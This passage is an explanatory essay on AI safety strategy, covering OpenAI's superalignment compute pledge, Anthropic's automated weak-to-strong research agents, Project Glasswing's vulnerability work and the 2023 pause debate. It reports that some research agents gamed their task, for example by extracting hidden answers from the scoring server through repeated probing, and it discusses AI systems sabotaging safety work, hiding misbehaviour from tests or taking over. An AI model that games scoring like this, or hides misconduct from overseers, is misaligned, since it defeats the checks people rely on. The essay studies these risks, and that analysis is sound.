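OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise. In August 2024 Altman described it as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. The original announcement doesn't quite fit either side's account. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the compute wasn't all meant for the Superalignment team. But OpenAI offered the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the safety of current products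 as separate work.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It then had to give superintelligence alignment 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly. If the company used 500 units in the fourth year, those 5 units would be 1% of that year's compute. OpenAI could also leave most of the 20 units until just before the four years end in July 2027, when the work might come too late to matter.

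Breaking up the team has some merit. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the idea seriously while granting that critics had reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted more testing of models in development and less theorising about future ones. Safety researchers who sit beside the people building a model may well find its faults sooner, but they are also easier to divert to product work when a product is late.

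The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, studied weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. Leike then moved to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, according to his homepage. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the same weak-to-strong problem.

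### Nine copies of Claude on one safety problem

In this problem, the weak model stands in for people and the strong model for a system much smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family of openly available models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels.

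The researchers scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 70% has recovered half the 20-point gap, so the method scores 0.5. In this example, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

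Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, and all of them could post findings on a shared forum, store code and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave every agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the data, and let it decide how to proceed. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Their results improved when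 they could run a small experiment first and drop an idea that failed.

Some of the methods they found are simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another, stranger method kept only the labels that best matched how the student already represented the examples internally, and scored 0.75.

The contest favored the agents. The human score came from tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Even so, $22 an hour is very cheap for research that makes any progress.

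The methods did less well on other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives results for two tasks that the researchers had held back. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still double the human score for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of the top performers, and it had scored 0.78 on the original task. So the researchers don't seem to have tried the 0.97 method on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and they tried only one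 simple way of doing so.

The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries, but it could do so because people knew the right answers and could follow what the agents had done.

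This research also has a capability externality. The 2023 paper's subtitle was *Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*, and a method that gets accurate work out of a model despite poor training labels would be valuable to any company that sells models. The score measures accuracy on ordinary tasks, so it can't show whether a strong model would obey a weak supervisor if it had reasons not to.

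### Is safety harder to automate than capabilities?

Anthropic chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success, and says in its summary that most alignment problems are messier. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, warned that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research for this reason. A capabilities team can test whether a new training method makes a model solve more problems or run more cheaply. It is harder for a safety team to test how a model will behave when it could get away with misbehaving, because a model that hides its misbehaviour well can pass the same tests as one that doesn't misbehave. The paper presents this difference in speedup as a possibility and says there is little data on it.

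A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argued that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can ultimately check their progress against revenue or chip production, while alignment researchers depend on human judgement, which can be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also try again after a failure, but a serious enough alignment failure may be permanent. The commenter concluded that society would have to slow capabilities research by law or social pressure, because no amount of effort on automated alignment could remove the problem. Carlsmith basically agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

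As a rough illustration, suppose AI does any work that a computer can check ten times as fast as people do, and the rest continues at human speed. If computers can check 90% of capabilities work, a 100-day project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. If they can check half of safety work, a 100-day project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast. In the earlier toy example, capabilities advanced by 1 unit a month and safety by 0.6. They would now advance by 5.3 and 1.1, so the gap would grow by 4.2 units a month instead of 0.4.

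Making safety research 5.3 times as fast too wouldn't solve the problem either, because the gap would still grow by 2.1 units a month. At any given level of capability, safety would be as far behind as without automation, but governments and companies would have about a fifth of the time to respond.

Mistakes are another worry. The plan is for AI agents to gather evidence that each new generation of AI is safe, and to take over more of the research each time until they outperform people at all of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could lead a company to release a misaligned system by accident, even if no agent sabotages the work. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear way to check the result, so the agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

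Suppose an assessment rests on 20 judgements, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Having nine more agents check the judgements may not help much if they are copies of the same model and miss the same errors.

One reply is that much safety research is ordinary engineering. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that alignment researchers also write and debug code, run models and collect data, and that AI is already good at much of this. Carlsmith adds that much alignment work resembles biology or physics, where people have a decent record of judging results and companies will pay to automate the judging. He is less hopeful about questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, such as how a kind of system nobody has built would behave. This work looks more like philosophy,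 where he thinks people's record is worse.

Another commenter objected that even ordinary science depends on noticing what is missing. A person can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out in a paper, but nobody can easily check the system's report that the paper is fine. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers face the same difficulty when they ask a model for a better design, so the objection doesn't show that alignment is worse off unless the model is deliberately holding back. This seems right but incomplete, because a safety team that misses a flaw may release something dangerous, while a capabilities team that misses a better design only gets a less impressive product.

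Anthropic hopes to reduce the part of alignment research that can't be measured. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train other agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research plan is good. Agents might also make up for poor taste in ideas by testing many of them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill in alignment research will be designing tests that agents can't game, which they found hard even when there was a right answer.

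### Who gets the helpers?

Even a safety team with excellent automated researchers can do little if the company gives the chips to other teams. The agents in Anthropic's experiment cost $18,000, but they worked on only two tiny models. Repeating the experiment on the most capable models would cost far more and compete with product development for chips, as the Superalignment team's requests did.

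Chan and colleagues want companies to record how they divide researchers and compute between safety and capabilities work, and how much AI speeds up each. Staff surveys would be the easiest way to start measuring the speedup. Controlled trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would give better evidence but take much more effort. The paper suggests that companies could report sensitive figures privately to governments, which might publish industry totals, and that outsiders could estimate headcounts and compute from public sources.

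These figures would be more useful than a promise like OpenAI's because they would show the share of current spending rather than a share of what a company owned years ago. They could still mislead, since a company might count work like RLHF as safety even if it mostly improves the product.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith has made the fullest case for combining automated safety research with capability restraint. He wrote *AI for AI safety* in March 2025, while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. He has since joined Anthropic, so he now has a stake in a company that follows much of this plan.

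Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI systems help build still better ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already control to make the next generation safe, then use that generation to do the same for the one after. The safety loop can keep the capabilities loop in check by outpacing or restraining it. If AI speeds up capabilities while safety still depends on human labour, he expects people to lose control fairly quickly, at least if alignment is hard and nobody slows down.

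His safety loop covers more than alignment research. AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in software before a rogue system exploits them, or forecast how dangerous the next model will be. Accelerating safety could also make slowing capabilities easier, if AI systems help find deals that rival states would accept and develop ways to verify that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model.

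Carlsmith sees three basic ways in which the plan could fail:

- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad, the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.
- AI systems that want power may sabotage safety research while doing honest work on capabilities.
- Systems clever enough to help may also be clever enough to take over, so people would need to have aligned them already.

He also has practical worries that AI may learn to do capabilities research long before it can do safety research, or that companies may not spend enough on safety. Companies may also use the plan as an excuse to build dangerous systems, since any more capable model could be a better safety researcher. OpenAI had adopted much the same plan in 2023 and, by most accounts, failed to supply the compute for it.

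Some people reject the idea of using AI to speed up safety research. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought human intelligence should be enhanced before anyone tries to solve alignment. That would probably require a long global pause in AI development. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help so early, given how hard such a pause would be to achieve.

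Another objection, from a critic in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, is that his simple model follows only one developer, with one level of capability and one level that it can handle safely, while everyone's survival depends on every developer staying within its own limit. Even if a careful company runs an excellent safety loop, a careless rival could still kill everyone, unless the company's methods spread or somebody restrains the rival.

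### When to slow down

Carlsmith thinks the best time to slow down may be when AI systems can greatly improve safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, a period he calls the "sweet spot". Slowing down earlier would give researchers extra time but weaker AI help, while slowing down later would mean relying on systems that could take over. Bostrom's case for a late pause uses much the same reasoning, but Carlsmith worries more that the period may be very short or may not exist. If AI is already speeding up capabilities research by then, companies could pass through it in months.

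The benefit of delaying a pause depends on how much of safety research AI can do. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, today's models make them 1.5 times as productive, and the next generation will make them 4 times as productive. A one-year pause now yields 150 researcher-years of work, and the same pause a generation later yields 400. But if half of safety research must still be done at human speed, no model can more than double the researchers' output, and the later pause yields at most 200.

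Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the companies fail to stop when the later moment comes. Waiting then provides an expected 267 researcher-years in the optimistic case and 133 in the pessimistic one, and the pessimistic figure is below the 150 available today. This risk gives people who think safety research is hard to automate another reason to slow down sooner. Those who expect automation to go well should save the pause for later, provided they have good grounds to believe the companies will stop.

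All this assumes that people can slow down only once. Carlsmith doubts it, because an early slowdown could give governments practice and build the institutions that a later one needs. Like others, he also doubts that developers who race to the edge would stop there.

A slowdown can also stall safety research, since researchers who stop building better models stop getting better AI assistants. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), therefore wants restraint that leaves room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI. A ban on training more capable models could still let safety teams run existing ones day and night, whereas a ban on nearly all AI work would end their access to these models. The narrower ban is harder to enforce because inspectors would have to tell whether an AI agent was improving safety methods or training methods,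 and an agent that can do the first can usually do the second.

He prefers repeated checks to one long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to show that they could handle the next, and the answer could depend on how close less careful rivals were. This takes time even if AI does nearly all the research, because experiments have to run and people have to decide whether to believe the results.

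Carlsmith also gives rough figures for the trade-off that McAleese described between the risks of AI and the risks of waiting. He puts an average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75%, and that of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence removed both dangers at once, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do that, but decades of delay might not. The estimate assumes a slowdown that binds everyone and has no side effects, which he admits is far from reality. It also assumes that people spend the extra time on safety, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a promise to do so won't be enough.

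## Giving defenders early access to new models

Carlsmith's safety loop includes using AI to repair weaknesses in software before anyone exploits them. In April 2026, Anthropic began doing this on a large scale. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that can let an attacker break into a computer system. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

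Anthropic's plan, Project Glasswing, used both framings. The company held back a dangerous capability from most people while defenders used it to speed up protection. But it delayed only access to the Mythos model, and kept developing more capable models.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June it invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

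The first partners had the model for about nine weeks before Anthropic released a public version on 9 June. The newcomers had a week at most, and had to meet security requirements before they could start.

Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

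Repairs are easiest to follow in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
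| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%. Anthropic said then that most reports were recent and that it expected many more patches soon. Maintainers have since patched more flaws, but they have also received more reports.

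The main limit on fixing flaws is how quickly people can work. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies can go faster when they fix their own code. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, perhaps because it relied on Anthropic's public list of individual findings. It also noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. The repairs may have come in time, or few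 of the flaws may have been worth attacking.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. It now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details against it later. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools and the partners had little or no head start. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was an advance over at least one earlier model, although the results for the two models come from different versions of Firefox.

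### How Anthropic widened access

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely. Less than three weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed position.

Anthropic relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If someone asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, or asked it most questions in biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without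 the cybersecurity safeguards.

Days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June, the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic later restored both models.

In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its checks. It tested the safeguards on 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 for teams with the lowest level of special access, and none for teams authorised to carry out test attacks.

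The defenders' head start therefore continues after Fable 5's release, until attackers get past the safeguards or somebody releases a similar model without them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. That would give the first partners a head start of 8 to 14 months, counting from April.

### The US government's 30-day programme

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It created a voluntary programme that gives the government early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

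Under the order, a participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public could get the model later still, although news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. An unsigned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long.

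The order is also meant to speed up repairs. It set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches matter most. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This help could matter more than the 30 days, since such organisations have few security staff and are unlikely to be among a company's first partners.

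The order rules out compulsory licensing, but the programme may be less voluntary than it sounds. In July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun deciding who could get early access to new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, but it objected to this as a long-term arrangement.

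Officials finished the programme's detailed rules in August without publishing them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the programme a de facto licensing system. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers or whether defenders use their early access well.

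### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader version of this strategy in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, such as secure software, better indoor air filters, faster vaccines and tools for checking claims online. D/acc resembles differential technological development but puts more weight on keeping power dispersed.

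Buterin was partly answering effective accelerationists, who want to speed up technology in general. He shared much of their optimism but thought that AI could end humanity, and that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He also worried that attempts to slow AI could put a few companies or governments in control of it. But he didn't reject slowing altogether, and in a 2025 follow-up he discussed cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two as a last resort.

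The earlier toy example shows the difference, in units a month:

| Approach | Capabilities | Safety | Monthly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Make everything 50% faster | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Make everything 50% slower | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Make only safety 50% faster | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Slowing both AI capabilities and safety work narrows the gap between them in any given month, but safety is still just as far behind when capabilities reach a given level. Speeding up defensive work improves the balance between defenders and attackers at every level of capability, provided that work doesn't also help attackers.

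Glasswing fits the defensive part of Buterin's idea better than the part about dispersing power. One company chose who could use the model, and its first partners included some of the largest companies in the world. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, point out that AI companies already seem to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay could leave the public much further behind. A longer head start for defenders also leaves everyone else further behind, which does the most harm if the chosen partners compete with those left out.

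### How long a head start do defenders need?

Suppose defenders know about a flaw and have a patch for it when the head start begins. Each month they install it on a share p of the systems that are still vulnerable. If attackers get the tool after m months, the share of systems still exposed is:

(1 − p)^m

| Head start | 5% patched each month | 20% patched each month | 40% patched each month |
|---|---|---|---|
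| 1 month | 95% exposed | 80% | 60% |
| 2 months | 90% | 64% | 36% |
| 6 months | 74% | 26% | 5% |
| 12 months | 54% | 7% | 0.2% |

A month of early access achieves little on its own unless defenders patch very quickly. If they patch 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, it takes more than ten months to bring the share still exposed below 10%.

Delaying a model's release and speeding up patching can partly substitute for each other. If defenders get access three months before release and patch 20% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 51% are still exposed at release. Doubling the head start cuts this to 26%, while doubling the patching rate instead cuts it to 22%. If developers can't delay release any longer, paying for more maintainers could do about as much good as a longer delay.

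The table is optimistic because it assumes that every flaw has a patch from the start. Suppose instead that only 12% do, roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November. After six months at 20% a month, the average flaw would still be open on about 91% of affected systems (1 − 0.12 × 0.74). Installing patches faster would barely change that figure, so writing more patches would be the first priority.

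Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The software company FOSSA cites figures from the security firm Rapid7 showing that the median time for a published flaw to reach the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year. If owners patch 20% of systems a month, only about 4% will have the patch after five days. Most flaws never reach the list, but when one does, owners of the affected systems have very little time to patch them.

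Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. From January 2027, it plans to give maintainers only 30 days for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may push maintainers to work faster, but when they can't, attackers will learn the details of unpatched flaws sooner.

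### Why biology is harder

Fist and Khan think defenders may be able to gain or keep an advantage in cybersecurity, and give Glasswing and the government's 30-day programme as examples. They are less hopeful about biology, because protecting people ahead of an attack is much harder than patching software. AI can already design working genomes for viruses, and the world might not be able to develop or distribute defences before someone uses AI to make a dangerous virus.

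A software patch costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and may not work against a virus that somebody designs later. Suppose a biological defence takes 12 months to develop and then reaches 5% of the remaining unprotected people each month. After a six-month head start, everyone is still exposed. After 18 months, about 74% (0.95⁶) still are. If a software patch were available from the start and reached 20% of the remaining unpatched systems each month, under 2% would still be exposed after 18 months.

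Air filters and protective masks, both on Buterin's list, work against many germs, so people can install or stockpile them before anyone knows which virus to expect. This work can start without a new model, and it needs years of steady funding more than a few weeks of early access. Such defenses weaken the contrast with software but don't remove it, because buildings and stockpiles take far longer to upgrade than most computers.

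When Anthropic released Fable 5, it gave Mythos 5 to security teams at once, but planned to lift the biology safeguards only later, for a small number of researchers. Those researchers may find new treatments, but their early access won't protect anyone else until the treatments reach patients. Until then, most protection against AI-designed viruses has to come from restricting who can use the capability and from safeguards that hold for years.

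## The 2023 call for a pause and the conditional commitments that followed

Project Glasswing delayed the public's access to one model, while Anthropic kept building stronger ones. Few people had openly argued for slowing AI development itself when Katja Grace published her essay in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Three months later, thousands of people signed a public letter calling for a pause. No company paused, but several promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic was the first to make such a promise and has since dropped the central part of it.

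### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace says that slowing down dangerous AI could mean reducing AI progress in general, for example by cutting its funding. It could also mean moving people and money from risky projects to other work, or halting a category of research until people are confident that it is safe. A funder who moves money from larger models to interpretability is slowing capabilities in her sense and also accelerating safety.

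She spent much of the essay answering people who dismissed the idea, some of whom thought it was futile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had warned that if the most careful developers held back, others would be able to destroy the world a year or two later. Grace replied that even a year or two could be valuable. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people spent an extra year on the problem, they would do 8,000 years of work. Relations between countries could also improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when Covid-19 spread. She suspected that the delay could be much longer, because regulation and public distaste often hold technologies back for more than a year or two.

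Others thought the public would never understand the danger. Grace had found it easy to discuss with strangers, including taxi drivers, though one reader replied that friends and family thought the idea was crazy. She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this. Geoffrey Irving gave a similar number in 2026.

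A third worry was that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends who worked on AI capabilities. Grace answered that many of these researchers were afraid too. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5–10%. She also used simple game-theory models to argue that racing to build AI makes little sense if winning could kill everyone.

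Grace used history to challenge the idea that valuable technologies are unstoppable. In the 1970s, geneticists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, and then resumed them. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research out of journals so that it wouldn't help Germany. Scientists in most countries avoid genetically modifying babies, although no worldwide treaty forbids it, and China imprisoned a researcher who did it. Neglect can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

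These cases show that people can hold a technology back, but not how often attempts succeed, because Grace chose only successful ones. Few of them involved companies already earning large sums from the technology, as AI companies do now. The nuclear secrecy was also part of a race, which the United States won.

One person who had read a draft later wrote that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared. The same reader worried that campaigners were winning support with arguments about jobs, copyright and disinformation that would also count against many technologies people are glad to have. ChatGPT was alarming people at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Grace's essay.

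### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale threats to humanity, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

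The signatories asked for faster safety work as well. They wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. The rules were meant to ensure that any system meeting them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of compute, and public money for technical safety research. Six months was very little time for all this. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team four months after the letter, it gave the team four years to solve alignment.

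The early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Decoder. Three DeepMind researchers and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

Outsiders would have struggled to check whether anyone complied. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, and the signatories offered no other measure of a model's power. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter and said the company was still building on GPT-4. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

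The clearest sign of a wider effect came from the European Parliament. In April 2023, a dozen members working on the EU's AI law responded to the institute with their own open letter. They rejected some of its more alarming claims but shared its main concern, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit on AI. Britain hosted one that November, though not necessarily because of the letter.

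Other claims that the pause letter had influence rest mostly on timing. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, a requirement similar to the tracking that the letter's signatories wanted. But officials were already working on AI policy, and the release of GPT-4 had given them a new reason to act quickly.

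In a 2025 statement, the institute instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. Unlike the six-month pause, the ban would not end without progress on safety.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

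Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed the kind of slowdown Grace had in mind. One of his two main reasons was that if unused compute and better methods built up during a slowdown (an "overhang"), a misaligned AI could take over more easily afterwards.

Suppose the compute behind the largest models normally doubles every six months. If companies keep buying chips during a six-month pause, they can double their compute as soon as it ends. This returns them to the old trend in one bigger jump, with no lasting delay. If investors instead lose interest and companies stop expanding, the only gain during the pause is an 18% improvement in chips. The companies then resume with 1.18 times their old compute and stay about four and a half months behind the old trend.

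The size of the overhang therefore depends on what people stop doing. A pause on large training runs doesn't prevent anyone from buying chips, but Grace's list of options also included limits on making and selling them. Even strict limits on chips would leave researchers free to find better algorithms in small experiments.

The rise of neural networks in image recognition is one likely example of overhang. By 2012, chips designed for video games were powerful enough to train large neural networks, but most researchers in the field used other methods. That year, a team in Toronto trained a network on two of these chips and entered it in the field's main competition. The network's error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. But this overhang built up through neglect, and nobody knows whether a deliberate pause would have the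 same effect.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, Grace's research group, looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped and then jumped back to its earlier trend, and found no good examples. That is mildly reassuring, but AI may be unusual because chips would keep improving for other customers during a pause in AI, whereas ships don't get faster while nobody builds them.

Grace thought steady progress might well be safer, because people make better choices when they aren't taken by surprise. Pushing ahead now might also use up money or hardware that would otherwise cause a sudden jump in capabilities later. But she knew of no decisive analysis and thought these arguments could go either way. They are strongest against a short pause on training alone, which is what the 2023 letter proposed.

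### Would only the careful developers slow down?

Shah's other reason was that limits would fall mainly on the companies that care most about safety. If campaigners persuade a government to restrict the compute of companies building AGI, the rule may bind companies that talk about AGI and employ safety teams, but not a company that calls AGI a fantasy and says it is only making powerful tools.

A company that slows down alone can also gain no more time than its lead over its rivals. Suppose a careful company is eight months ahead of a careless one. If it pauses for six months, it still reaches dangerous AI first, six months later than it would have. If it pauses for a year, the careless company gets there first, eight months later than the careful one would have. The other four months of the pause add no delay, and the careless company decides how to use the technology.

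Grace replied that people often ask what "we" should do while thinking only of AI safety researchers or the United States. She argued that if the United States would accept limits but fears that China would carry on, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. She also pointed out that countries with very different cultures have set similar limits on several risky technologies.

Her answer to the worry that regulators don't understand AI is less helpful here. She argued that uninformed rules slow industries down every day, so a slowdown doesn't require good rules. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but Shah was worried about which companies the rules would slow. To meet his objection, lawmakers would need to regulate something they can measure, such as the compute used in a training run, and apply the limit regardless of what the developer says it is building.

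### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

For most of its history, MIRI tried to accelerate safety by working on mathematical questions such as how a superintelligence could reason reliably about itself. At the end of 2020, it told its supporters that its main research programme had largely failed. Yudkowsky still saw little hope in restraint. In a 2022 passage that Grace quoted, he wrote that if powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

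The next year, he called for something close to that in a *Time* magazine article, which demanded an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He had declined to sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In January 2024, MIRI announced that its first priority was now an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, followed by informing the public and then technical research.

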